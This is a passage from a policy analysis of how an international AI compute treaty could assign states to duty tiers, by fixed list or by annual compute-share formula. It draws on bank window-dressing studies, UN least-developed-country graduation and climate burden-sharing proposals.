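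China's compute has kept growing, since the 7% in nine months of 2024 was a larger amount than the 11% in all of 2023. Its share has fallen because American companies have bought even more. China would end 2026 with about 7% of the total if it obtained 5% of that year's new compute, and would stay just under 10% if it obtained 10%. The lower outcome is more likely after 2026 if export controls hold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

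With a 10% threshold, an annual recalculation could release China from the upper tier while its compute was still growing, leaving only the United States there. A fixed list from 2022 would keep China in the tier. That list would be out of date by the 10% threshold, but few American senators would vote for a treaty that applied the threshold every year.

**At 5%**, the list appears not to have changed. China is safely above the line if the treaty body counts smuggled chips. Without them, its companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. No third state seems close. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. That site has about a gigawatt of computing equipment, or perhaps 1.2 million H100-equivalents if its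 chips are like Abilene's. That would be less than 5% of the compute running in mid-2026, so those European data centres would fall below the line even if they were counted together.

**At a 1% threshold**, states would move on and off the list. In late 2022 Italy opened Leonardo, a supercomputer with almost 14,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, equivalent to about 4,400 H100s. That was 1.6% of all the compute in Epoch AI's count for that year, though including older chips missing from the count could bring the share below 1%. By 2026 Leonardo's share was about 0.01%, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy name Italy among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Italy may therefore have qualified for the list in 2022, but it no longer would.

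Malaysia, by contrast, has probably risen above 1%. The cloud company Megaspeed alone had about 86,000 chips in the region by Nvidia's count. If they are as fast on average as the ones that went missing, they amount to around 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2% of the compute running at the end of 2025. Malaysia also hosts data centres for much larger companies, so it probably stayed above 1% in 2026. A list from 2022 would almost certainly have left Malaysia out, and one from 2024 may have too.

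**An absolute threshold** goes out of date fastest. In 2022, 100,000 H100-equivalents was more than a third of all the compute sold that year, and probably more than China had. Two years later it was 1.5% of the world total, and by the end of 2026 it was 0.2%. If negotiators had used this threshold to draw up a list in 2022, the list would have named only the United States.

### What the old lists still cover

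| List | Wrongly on it in 2026 | Wrongly off it in 2026 | World compute still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or 2024, at 10% | Perhaps China | Nobody | 82% |
| 2022 or 2024, at 5% | Nobody | Nobody known | 82% |
| 2022, at 1% | Perhaps Italy | Probably Malaysia, perhaps others | At least 82% |
| 2024, at 1% | Smaller hosts that have built little since | Perhaps Malaysia | At least 82% |
| 2022, at 100,000 H100-equivalents | Nobody | China, Malaysia, the UAE and others | 72% |
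| 2024, at 100,000 H100-equivalents | Nobody | The UAE, perhaps Malaysia | At least 82% |

The coverage figures come from the import data, in which the United States has 72% of the compute sold since 2022 and China has about 10%. In May 2025, the two countries together had about 90% of the compute in known clusters.

These figures have held up because the largest holder is also the largest buyer. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. If world compute grew 2.6-fold a year, nearly two fifths of all compute sold since 2022 was sold in that half-year, which implies that the American share was about 68% at the end of 2025. The owner and cluster data give higher figures for earlier dates, so the level is uncertain, but the import data show a clear rise. If American buyers keep taking 78%, the country's share will reach 77% by early 2028, leaving less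 than a quarter of the world's compute to all other states, including China.

For a treaty that uses tiers to share out costs, a list from 2022 with a 5% threshold would still work in 2026. Leaving out the UAE would exempt half a per cent or slightly more of the world's compute. The climate convention's list went much further out of date, although over more than thirty years.

Coverage looks less reassuring in absolute terms. The 18% of compute outside the United States and China comes to about 7.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, more than the entire world had bought by the end of 2024. The two new buildings in Abu Dhabi account for only 170,000 of these. Yet they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training, in under two hours on the assumptions that draft uses for smaller clusters. They could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the lower end of Stauffacher's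 proposed threshold, in about a week. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, but even three weeks would be quick. If the upper tier's main duty is to accept inspections of possible training sites, a list that covers 82% of the world's compute can still leave out places where a company could train a dangerous system.

### The Gulf in 2030

By 2030 the UAE's share will depend at least as much on other countries' construction as on its own. If world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year from the end of 2026, 1.9 billion H100-equivalents will be running by the end of 2030. Even at four million per gigawatt, about twice the efficiency expected for 2028, they would draw about 475 gigawatts, some 43 times New York City's peak demand. Growth will probably slow before then. The total would be 670 million if world compute doubled each year, or 270 million if it grew 1.6-fold a year.

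The table applies these totals to the Gulf plans. It assumes that the first gigawatt in the UAE is complete by the end of 2028, with 1.9 million H100-equivalents, and that each later gigawatt holds four million. The four million figure matches Epoch AI's very rough estimate for the whole campus. The row with a delay assumes that the other four gigawatts would have opened at a steady pace in 2029 and 2030, then delays everything by 18 months.

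| Running at the end of 2030 | H100-equivalents | World grows 1.6-fold a year | Doubles each year | Grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, all 5 gigawatts on time | 18 million | 6.6% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| UAE, 2 gigawatts after an 18-month delay | 5.9 million | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| UAE, first gigawatt only | 1.9 million | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain's 1.9 gigawatts | 7.6 million | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

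The UAE passes 5% in only one case, where it finishes everything on time while the rest of the world slows down sharply. This is unlikely, because whatever slowed construction elsewhere, such as a shortage of chips or money, would probably also slow it in Abu Dhabi. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could each pass 1% in several cases, so a list drawn up in 2026 with a 1% threshold might be wrong about both by 2030. With a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the UAE would be on the list in every case, as would dozens of other states.

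Announced dates are a weak basis for choosing between the rows. In a chart of planned clusters, for example, the Federal Reserve counted small projects with no stated year as opening by 2030, and it left out China because too little is known about Chinese plans. The war adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail global data centre construction but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The Gulf states' shares would fall most if both judgments proved right.

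The next large hosts are hard to name in advance because small differences in how quickly countries open data centres change the candidates. In the ranking by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, India would rise from fifth place to second if it could open data centres a year sooner, and the United States would fall from second to fifth if its projects slipped by a year. Construction gives better warning because it takes years and is visible by satellite from the first earthworks. Abilene needed more than two years from groundbreaking to its planned completion, and Epoch AI expects the later American sites to take about three, so a state that will cross a threshold in 2029 will probably be pouring foundations by 2027.

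## How would states respond to a formula that is rerun every year?

Current estimates of China's and the Gulf states' compute shares do not account for how governments and companies would react to a treaty. If a formula set duties every year, they would have reasons to build, move or report chips differently. No treaty has used such a formula for compute, but regulators have long scored large banks every year, and economists have measured how the banks respond.

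### Four ways to change a share

Suppose a treaty counts the chips running on 31 December, and the world total is 40 million H100-equivalents. States with at least 3% of that total, or 1.2 million, have heavier duties.

A government just below the threshold can stay there by delaying new capacity until after the counting date. State C has 1.1 million H100-equivalents running in mid-December and a new building ready to add another 150,000. If the building opens at once, C has 3.1% of world compute and enters the upper tier. If it opens on 2 January, C's share on the counting date is 2.75%, so C loses about two weeks of computing in one building but avoids a year of heavier duties. C may not need to delay again. If world compute grows 2.6-fold over the next year, the threshold rises to 3.1 million H100-equivalents, and C can more than double its compute without reaching it.

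If the treaty assigns chips to the state where their owner is based, companies can change a state's share on paper. For example, State A's companies might own 1.45 million H100-equivalents, a 3.6% share. If they sell 300,000 of these to a foreign firm on 30 December, with a contract to buy them back on 2 January, A's share on the counting date falls to 2.9%, although the chips stay in place and keep running. Physically moving the chips would be much harder, but if the treaty counts only running chips, switching them off for a day would have the same effect.

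States may also misreport their compute. State D has 1.3 million H100-equivalents and leaves 120,000 out of its declaration, which reduces its share from 3.25% to 2.96%. The omission also shrinks the world total, so an honest state with 2.995% rises to 3.004% and takes on duties it should not have. If compute brings votes, states are tempted to exaggerate. With one vote for each full percentage point, C could declare 150,000 scrapped or undelivered chips as running and get three votes instead of two. Using one figure for both payments and votes would give states reasons both to understate and to exaggerate their compute, but these might not balance, as the demand for larger IMF quotas shows.

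Finally, a state may build less, depending on the duty. If states split a $1 billion treaty budget by compute share, a data centre that raises A's share from 0.2% to 3.6% adds $34 million a year to its bill. That is about 0.1% of the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE, so it would hardly deter anyone. A rule that inspectors must approve new sites before they open could cost far more. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's estimates of delay costs imply that a three-month wait would cut the lifetime value of a gigawatt site by more than $1.2 billion, if losses grow in proportion to size and time.

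### What banks do at the end of the year

Most of the data behind the Basel Committee's scores come from the last day of a bank's financial year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking briefly around that date, a practice economists call window dressing. Repurchase agreements, or repos, make this easier. In these very short-term loans, one side sells a security and promises to buy it back, much like the imaginary sale of A's chips.

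In *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018) used supervisory data to reconstruct quarterly scores for 97 euro area banks from the third quarter of 2014 to the end of 2017. Eight were on the list of globally important banks, and another 14 had to report data for the scoring. The researchers then tested whether scores fell more in the last quarter than in others, controlling for each bank's capital, liquidity and repo activity. In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) did the same for 166 EU banks from late 2014 to early 2020, including 13 that had been on the list at least once.

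| Average fall in score in the last quarter, in points | Behn and colleagues | Garcia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Banks outside the scoring exercise | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Banks that report data but are not on the list | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Banks on the list | 13.9 | About 20 |

Each bucket on the list spans 100 points, so an average fall of this size matters mainly to banks close to a boundary. Behn and colleagues found that reporting banks made larger cuts if they had been within 20 or 30 points of a boundary the year before. Some banks in the later study cut their scores by more than 70 points.

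Garcia and colleagues also compared banks' official scores with estimated scores for the quarters before and after. Without the year-end dip, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year. Three would have joined the list and ten would have been in a higher bucket. The dip reduced the 13 banks' capital requirements by an estimated €31 billion a year. Several banks shrank and grew back on the same schedule year after year. The estimates depend on the activity of banks outside the EU, which is part of the total. Even if the total had also fallen by 15% at the end of each year, 11 banks would still have gained.

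Banks have other reasons to shrink in December, including taxes, levies and customers who want cash. One comparison in the study suggests that the capital rule matters too. Some listed banks face a national requirement at least as high as the international one, so a lower score would not reduce the capital they must hold. Those banks did not shrink more than other reporting banks.

The best causal evidence comes from Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*. They studied 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022, starting several years before the extra capital requirements began in 2016. Banks near a bucket boundary and banks far from one behaved similarly in the early years, but those near a boundary later cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end. The researchers attribute about half of the year-end fall in derivatives, or some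 €30 trillion in face value, to the scoring rules. This is a large response, given that the derivatives indicator makes up only a fifteenth of the score. Their result for repos was weaker.

### A slow repair

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with full-year averages, preferably of daily values. Banks would still report once a year. The International Banking Federation (2024) opposed daily or monthly averaging because of its cost and practical difficulty. The committee had planned a trial during 2026 and full use from January 2027, but it finished the new rules only in October 2026, more than ten years after the capital requirements began to apply.

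American regulators are making a similar change. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposes daily averages for items that banks can adjust quickly, such as derivatives, and monthly averages for some others. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that on 1 December the Fed's head of supervision expected to finish the wider package soon. If a compute treaty started with a single counting date, changing that rule might take as long, especially if the states that benefited from it had a vote.

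### How far the bank evidence applies to states

The 20-point fall that Garcia and colleagues found is about 7% of the average score of the listed banks in their sample. If a state cut its compute by the same proportion for the count, its share could drop from 3.2% to just under 3%. An honest change in method, such as the revised estimate for Google's chips, could move the share by about as much. Window dressing on this scale would affect only the few states whose tier was already in doubt.

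The bank evidence applies best to ownership and rental contracts, which companies can change quickly. It applies least to a count of installed chips by location, because a government cannot temporarily move a gigawatt data centre the way a bank can let a repo expire overnight. A bank also controls its own balance sheet, while most governments would have to persuade private companies to delay construction or sell their chips. That would be easier where the state backs the main company, as Saudi Arabia does with Humain.

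States have more room to lie than banks do, because bank supervisors can demand records and punish false reports. The studies mostly measured the legal timing of real transactions and contain little evidence about how often anyone would falsify a count, so they may understate how much states would manipulate their counts if inspectors had weak powers.

Some responses to a formula are ones its designers want. Behn and colleagues also found a long-run decline in the scores of listed banks, as regulators wanted. A state that built less to avoid duties under a compute treaty would be doing what the drafters intended if the treaty's purpose were to slow the growth of AI, but this would be an unwanted side effect if the purpose were only to inspect data centres.

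### Losing duties while compute grows

When the threshold is a share of world compute, a state can leave the upper tier without hiding anything or building less, as the imaginary state B did. Suppose state E starts with 2 million H100-equivalents and doubles its compute every year, while the world total grows 2.6-fold. The table compares a 3% threshold with an absolute threshold of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which equals 3% of the world total at the start.

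| Year | World | State E | E's share | Upper tier at 3%? | Upper tier at 1.2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 million | 2 million | 5.0% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 104 million | 4 million | 3.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 270 million | 8 million | 2.96% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 703 million | 16 million | 2.3% | No | Yes |

E loses its heavier duties after two years, when it has four times as much compute as at the start. Under the assumptions in the draft by Scher and colleagues, E's chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 14 hours at the start and in three and a half hours when the duties end. E's own conduct did not end the duties, and E could not have predicted that they would end without knowing what every other state would build.

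The United States scores its largest banks both ways. The relative score divides a bank's activity by a world total that changes every year, and the fixed score multiplies it by fixed amounts. The bank must meet whichever requirement is higher. According to the Federal Reserve, the eight American banks on the list grew rapidly after 2019. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, their relative scores fell by 3% in aggregate, while their fixed scores rose by 18%. The Fed chose fixed amounts in 2015 partly so that a bank's score would depend only on its own activities, which makes planning easier.

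The Fed now thinks the fixed scores have risen too far, because they do not allow for inflation and economic growth. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six American banks face higher requirements at home than under the Basel rules. The Fed has proposed dividing most of the fixed amounts by 1.2 and then adjusting them each year for growth in the American economy. It argues that a bank's importance is relative, so a bank becomes less of a danger to the economy when it grows more slowly than the economy does.

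This argument applies to payments under a compute treaty, since it is reasonable to judge a state's ability to pay relative to other states', but it does not apply to dangerous training runs, because E's chips can do the same work however many chips other countries have. As algorithms improve, a threshold tied to danger should fall, which would bring more states into the upper tier. Even if the threshold stayed at 1.2 million, it would equal less than 0.2% of world compute after three years.

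### Strategy under a fixed list

A fixed list would remove the reason for these yearly manoeuvres, because nothing a state did in December would change its tier. But states would bargain hard over the first list, as they did over the 44 states in the test-ban treaty. They would also bargain over a formula to some extent, because governments can run each proposed version on current data before they sign, then argue for the one that suits them, as IMF members do over quotas.

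A state could also gain more from a delay under a fixed list. If C delayed its new building until negotiators had drawn up the list, it would keep its lighter duties until the parties amended the treaty, rather than for one year as under the annual formula. Negotiators could prevent this by basing the list on a past date, as the nuclear treaty did.

Relocation is harder to prevent. Companies could avoid a three-month approval period by building in an unlisted state, and the list would not change however much they built there. A 2022 list with a 5% threshold would still cover 82% of world compute in 2026, but this is limited evidence of how much a list would cover under a treaty, because no treaty was giving companies a reason to leave the listed states during those years. Export controls provide some evidence that companies respond to such rules, since Chinese firms have rented chips abroad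 that they could not import.

Companies also care about power, chips and political risk, so a light duty, such as a few weeks of inspections, would probably move few data centres. Duties that delayed projects in listed states by a year could change where companies build, because a year's difference is enough to reorder the ranking by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy.

An annual formula limits relocation, because a state that attracts enough data centres enters the upper tier itself. But a company could split 4 million H100-equivalents evenly among four states that had no other chips. Each would then have 2.5% of a world total of 40 million, which is below the threshold. The treaty could address this by placing some duties on the company's home state, wherever the chips are. To escape those duties, the company would have to move its headquarters or control of the business, which is harder than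 choosing another site.

### Checks and what they leave

| Response | Check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying chips until after the count | A counting date drawn at random after the year ends | States that stay below the threshold all year |
| Selling chips for a few days | Counting chips with a buy-back agreement as the seller's | Lasting transfers to foreign affiliates |
| Under-reporting | Matching declarations against chip sales | Smuggled chips and chips made at home |
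| Over-reporting to gain votes | Inspecting a random sample of declared chips | Old chips that a state keeps running only to be counted |
| Building less | Duties that rise in small steps | Some deterrence, which the drafters may want |
| Building in states with lighter duties | Placing training rules on the company's home state | Companies that move their headquarters |
| Losing duties as other states grow | An absolute threshold for inspections | An upper tier that keeps getting larger |

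A random date would work well against brief changes. If A's companies sold their chips for three days, the chance that the chosen date fell within those days would be less than 1%. Every state would need the same date, and the register would have to record when each chip started running or changed hands, so that officials could reconstruct the count for any day. But chance would affect honest states too. A data centre that opened on 1 October would have about a one-in-four chance of being included that year. Averaging avoids this, but it includes only part of a new site's capacity in its first year.

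Checks against chip sales require the chip designers' own records, because outside estimates of total sales are far too rough to reveal D's missing 120,000 H100-equivalents, which are only 0.3% of the world total. The designers' records would show the delivery, and other states would have a reason to press D about it because D's omission raises their own shares.

This check is weakest for a state that makes its own chips, because the company with the sales records answers to the government under suspicion. China is the main example. Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by well over 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to hide an omission as large as D's. An error of that size would not take China below 3%, but it could affect whether China reaches a 10% threshold or how much it pays.

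Location checks can help with chips that a state has declared. A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five types of check, including video inspections and satellite positioning. In an interview with Tavenner, one of the researchers said that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four of their standards, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. But officials can send signals only to chips they know about, so finding an undeclared cluster would still require intelligence or an inspector at the right building.

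## Which designs combine a list with a formula?

A treaty can use a list for some purposes and a formula for others. Negotiators could name the United States and China in the text and apply a formula to all other countries, or adopt a list that expires after three years. At least four combinations are possible, and they differ most in what happens when governments cannot agree.

### Four combinations

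One option is a list that expires. Members adopt it for a few years, then run the formula again to draw up the next one, as the UN does with its budget scale. Governments know in advance when their duties might change, but the list goes out of date between renewals. The treaty also needs a default in case members miss the renewal deadline. States favoured by the old list can stall if it stays in force, as they can at the IMF, and states that dislike inspections can stall if all duties lapse. The safest default is probably to apply the formula's latest result until members adopt a new list.

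Another option is a named core plus a threshold. The treaty names the few states whose participation is essential, and any other state joins them in the upper tier when its compute share passes a set level. The core states stay in that tier regardless of their shares, so China could not drop out of it just because American companies were building faster.

In a third design, a formula assigns every tier, but a change takes effect only after a notice period. The list of important banks works in nearly this way.

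The fourth design also starts from a formula, but members can vote to reject its result. A result is much harder to block if the treaty requires two thirds to reject it than if it requires two thirds to approve it. With 90 states voting, 31 opponents could block approval, but a rejection would take 60 votes. Most states would be below the threshold and might reject one another's promotions out of solidarity, so the treaty could also require a majority of upper-tier states to support a rejection.

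| Design | What sets a state's duty | If members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring list | The list for the current term | Depends on the default in the treaty |
| Named core plus threshold | Its name in the text, or its latest share | The core stays and new states still join |
| Formula with notice | Its latest share, after the notice period | The change takes effect |
| Formula with a rejection vote | Its latest share, unless enough members object | The change takes effect |

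### How countries leave the UN's poorest group

The UN's category of least developed countries (LDCs) is the best-tested example of moving states between tiers by rule. LDCs receive benefits such as duty-free access to the European market, and lose them when they graduate from the category because their circumstances have improved.

Every three years the Committee for Development Policy, a panel that advises the UN, tests countries on income per head averaged over three years, an index of health and education, and an index of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. *Identification of Eligible Countries* (United Nations) gives the 2024 thresholds for joining the list of least developed countries, and *The 2024 triennial review of the list of least developed countries* (UN Committee for Development Policy, 2024) gives the thresholds for leaving it.

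| Measure | To join | To leave |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head, 2020–22 average | $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above |
| Human assets index | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| Vulnerability index | 36 or above | 32 or below |
| How many a country must meet | All three, at one review | Two, at two reviews in a row |

The gap between the income thresholds for joining and leaving the list keeps countries from moving back and forth. Nepal's average income was $1,300, just $6 below the threshold for leaving but well above the one for joining, so a small revision to its data could not have moved it from one threshold to the other. A country can also qualify to leave on very high income alone. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Review of the least developed country criteria* (2023) set the level for this exception at three times the normal income threshold, for countries whose other weaknesses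 do not have external structural causes.

The second review identifies countries whose progress does not last. Sixteen LDCs met the criteria in 2021, but three of them no longer did in 2024. Zambia, for example, stopped meeting them because its income fell. The committee can also consider evidence beyond the figures. Myanmar passed all three tests in 2024, but the committee deferred its decision because the data did not reflect the damage since the 2021 military takeover.

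According to the United Nations' *Graduation process and the CDP*, the committee may recommend graduation after a country passes twice. The Economic and Social Council then endorses the recommendation, and the General Assembly sets a date, normally three years later. A country that first qualifies in 2024 would therefore leave in about 2030. A country can join the category only if it consents, but the committee only has to consider its views before recommending that it leave.

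Governments have often delayed graduation. The committee recommended Tuvalu for graduation in 2012 and Kiribati in 2018, but the Council has repeatedly put off a decision on both. Tuvalu's income per head is more than five times the threshold, although the country is also extremely vulnerable to climate change. The committee has warned that keeping such countries in the group for long periods damages the category's credibility.

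Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal were all due to leave the UN's list of least developed countries on 24 November 2026, but only Laos did, according to WTO (2026). Bangladesh had first qualified to leave in 2018, and by 2024 its income was about twice the threshold. But its new government asked for three more years, citing political disruption and, as the Atlantic Council reports, projected export losses of $17.5 billion a year.

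The committee agreed that some delay was appropriate if Bangladesh made progress on reforms, according to the United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status*. The Financial Express's *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) reports that the committee preferred a delay shorter than three years, the length of all five earlier extensions. The General Assembly nevertheless gave both Bangladesh and Nepal until 24 November 2029 (Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026)), in a unanimous decision (IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026)). Bangladesh will thus have had at least 11 years between first meeting the criteria and losing the benefits.

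*The LDC category as of January 2025* (UN Committee for Development Policy, 2025) lists only eight countries that have graduated from the category, starting with Botswana in 1994. That is still more than under the climate convention, where no state that still exists has left Annex I. The data give the committee a reason to raise a country's case every three years, whether or not its government wants to discuss it.

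Delaying the end of Bangladesh's trade benefits by a few years does limited harm to anyone else, but a similar delay in a compute treaty could exempt a state while it built most of its data centres. A drafter who borrowed the two-review test would therefore need much shorter intervals between reviews, and a limit on extensions in the treaty itself.

### Two climate formulas that governments did not adopt

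Researchers proposed replacing the climate convention's annexes long before the Paris Agreement. One proposal, the multi-stage approach, kept tiers but would have moved countries between them by rule. den Elzen, Berk and Lucas (2004), in *Simplified Multi-Stage and Per Capita Convergence*, worked out three versions for the Dutch environment ministry. Countries in stage 1 would have no numerical targets, those in stage 2 would limit the growth of their emissions, and those in stage 3 would cut them. All Annex I countries would be in stage 3 after 2012.

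A country would leave stage 1 when an index of capability and responsibility reached 5. The index adds income per head, in thousands of dollars adjusted for prices, to annual emissions per head, in tonnes. In 1995 the United States scored 28 + 26 = 54, East Asia including China scored 3 + 4 = 7, and South Asia scored 2 + 2 = 4. Adding dollars to tonnes is arbitrary. The researchers said the two should in principle be weighted, but they kept equal weights because the result matched the existing Annex I fairly well.

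The three versions used different rules for entering stage 3. One compared a country's emissions per head with the world average, and another required an index of 12. The third set the length of stage 2 in years by dividing 70 by a country's emissions per head in tonnes, so a country emitting five tonnes per head would spend 14 years in that stage.

Other countries' actions would move a threshold based on the world average, and compute shares have the same drawback. As rich countries cut their emissions, the average would fall and some fairly poor countries would have to make cuts early. Small changes in the threshold also had large effects. In the more ambitious scenario, East Asia would enter stage 3 in 2020 if the threshold was 100% of the world average, in 2025 at 110% and in 2030 at 120%. China's entry largely determined how much the rich countries had to cut, so negotiators would have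 fought over the exact percentage.

Greenhouse Development Rights, a proposal from researchers and campaigners, replaced tiers with a percentage of the world's climate bill for each country. The first edition, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, defines a country's capacity as all personal income above $9,000 a year. Someone who earns $20,000 adds $11,000, and someone who earns $8,000 adds nothing. The country's responsibility is its emissions since 1990, excluding those from consumption below the same income line.

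The formula uses individual incomes because national averages don't show how many rich people live in poor countries. If everyone in a country earns $8,000, its capacity is zero. If half earn $2,000 and half earn $14,000, the average is the same but the capacity is $2,500 per head. The combined formula assigned 34.3% of the global bill to the United States, 26.6% to the EU, 7.0% to China and 0.3% to India.

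The revised edition of *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2008) was followed by an update (Greenhouse Development Rights, 2009) that gives each country a yearly series of shares instead of a single figure. China's share rises from 5.5% in 2010 to 10.4% in 2020 and 15.3% in 2030. The update also explains that new World Bank data had shown earlier estimates of the size of developing economies to be far too high. Better statistics could therefore change what a country owes even if the formula stayed the same.

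Governments adopted neither proposal, and no single decision explains why, but each asked important countries to give up a great deal. The multi-stage approach would have split the developing countries' negotiating group, whose members shared an interest in staying exempt. It also required large cuts from rich countries with high emissions per head. Greenhouse Development Rights would have assigned the United States more than a third of the cost. It would also have ended the developing countries' exemption because, as Greenhouse Development Rights (2012) stresses, every country would have owed something. The framework's inventors admitted from the start that it was outside the range of proposals then under discussion, and they offered it partly as a standard for judging others.

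Formulas also failed to settle the argument about fairness. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (2025), one of many attempts to calculate such targets, finds that value judgements substantially affect each country's allowance in the short run. A government can therefore usually find a respectable formula that favours it.

After the Copenhagen climate talks collapsed in 2009, negotiators moved towards letting states set their own targets. In *Climate Contributions and the Paris Agreement*, Chan calls this structure radically different from Kyoto's. According to Oxford Climate Policy, one of the main architects of the Paris Agreement said the French hosts had wanted "to get out of burden sharing and carbon budgets".

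A compute treaty might face fewer difficulties because it would place heavy duties on only a few states, at least at first. But if its purpose was to inspect dangerous sites, it could not let each state choose its own duty, as the Paris Agreement does.

### Averages, lags and margins

The multi-stage researchers expected reliable data to arrive three to five years late. They also assumed that a country would enter a new stage at least five years, and more likely ten, after crossing a threshold. They recommended averaging the data over five to ten years because single-year figures fluctuate and are open to manipulation. These periods may suit emissions, but they are far too long for compute. China's projected share of the climate bill took ten years to nearly double, whereas a state whose compute grows fivefold a year can double its compute share in about a year.

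**Data lag** is the time between the count and the period in which the result applies. Suppose officials count chips on 31 December 2027, spend 2028 checking the figures, and use them to set duties for 2029. The data are one year old when the duties start and two years old when they end, or 18 months old on average. If a state had one million H100-equivalents at the count and its stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it would have about 4.2 million (2.6^1.5 million) after 18 months, but its duties would still be based on one million.

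The lag has a smaller effect on shares. If every state's compute grows at the same rate, old data give the right shares. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year and one state's grows fivefold, the 18-month-old figure understates that state's share by a factor of (5 ÷ 2.6)^1.5, or about 2.7. For a state whose compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the old figure overstates the share by more than a quarter. A treaty with an absolute threshold could allow for the lag by setting the threshold lower. At 2.6-fold annual growth, it would need a threshold of about 240,000 H100-equivalents at the count to cover states that will have a million in the middle of the year when the duties apply.

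**An averaging window** adds to the lag. For the state that grows fivefold, the average of its last three annual shares is about 60% of its latest share, and a five-year average is about 40%. The treaty also has to specify whether officials average the annual shares or divide the state's total compute over three years by the world's total over the same years. The second method gives more weight to recent years, because world compute is much larger in them, so the two methods can put the same state on opposite sides of a threshold.

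**Entry and exit margins** handle small errors with less delay than averages do. With a 5% threshold, a state might enter the upper tier at 5.5% and leave it at 4.5%. A revision like the one to Google's chips, which could cut another state's share by about a twentieth, would then rarely change any state's tier. The delay is short, since the state that grows fivefold would go from 5% to 5.5% in less than two months.

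The margins for entry and exit can differ. The LDC rules make it hard to lose benefits, which is sensible for poor countries with fragile economies. For inspections, the bigger mistake would be to release a state too early, so a treaty could add a state at exactly 5% and remove it only after two years below 4%.

**A phase-in** introduces a new duty gradually after a state crosses the threshold. If a state's share of the budget rises from 2% to 5%, it could pay an extra percentage point each year for three years, while other states cover the difference. A treaty could also phase in inspections, for instance by requiring a full register of sites immediately and opening the sites to visits three months later.

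The delays from these devices add up, even though each device is easy to justify on its own. A three-year average, a second test and a notice period might each postpone a state's entry by a year, on top of the data lag.

### Five states under four designs

This example uses five imaginary states, unrelated to those in earlier examples. They start with 7.0, 1.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 million H100-equivalents, which add up to the world total of 10 million. Each state's compute grows at a constant rate, and a state belongs in the upper tier if it has at least 5% of world compute.

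| Share of world compute | Yearly growth | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2.6-fold | 70.0% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 68.8% | 61.9% |
| State B | 2.2-fold | 15.0% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| State C | 5-fold | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.3% | 13.4% | 23.3% |
| State D | 1.5-fold | 4.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
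| State E | 2.6-fold | 10.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| C, three-year average | | | | 2.3% | 4.4% | 8.2% | 14.7% |

C's early years resemble those of a small host that opens its first very large data centres, though no real state could keep growing fivefold for long. A fixed list from year 0 contains A, B and E. In this example, the named core is the same three states, and any other state joins when its annual share reaches 5%.

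| Design | When C enters | When B leaves | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Never, without an amendment | Never, without an amendment | Exempts C even when it has 23% of world compute |
| Annual share | Year 3 | Year 6 | Releases B although its compute has grown more than a hundredfold |
| Three-year average | Year 4 | Year 7 | Exempts C for a year in which its compute grows from 12.5 to 62.5 million |
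| Named core plus threshold | Year 3 | Never, without an amendment | Keeps B in the upper tier even if its share becomes tiny |

The data first meet each test on these dates, but on the banks' timetable, C's duties would begin two years later. If the growth rates held, C would by then have 23% of the world's compute under the annual-share test, or 37% under the three-year-average test.

The fixed list performs better when judged by the share of world compute it covers than by its membership. The listed states still have 92% of world compute in year 3, when C should have joined, but 77% by year 5.

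C's tier in year 3 depends on how its share is averaged. The mean of its last three annual shares is 4.4%, too low to qualify, but dividing its combined compute for those years by the world's combined total gives 6.0%, which is high enough.

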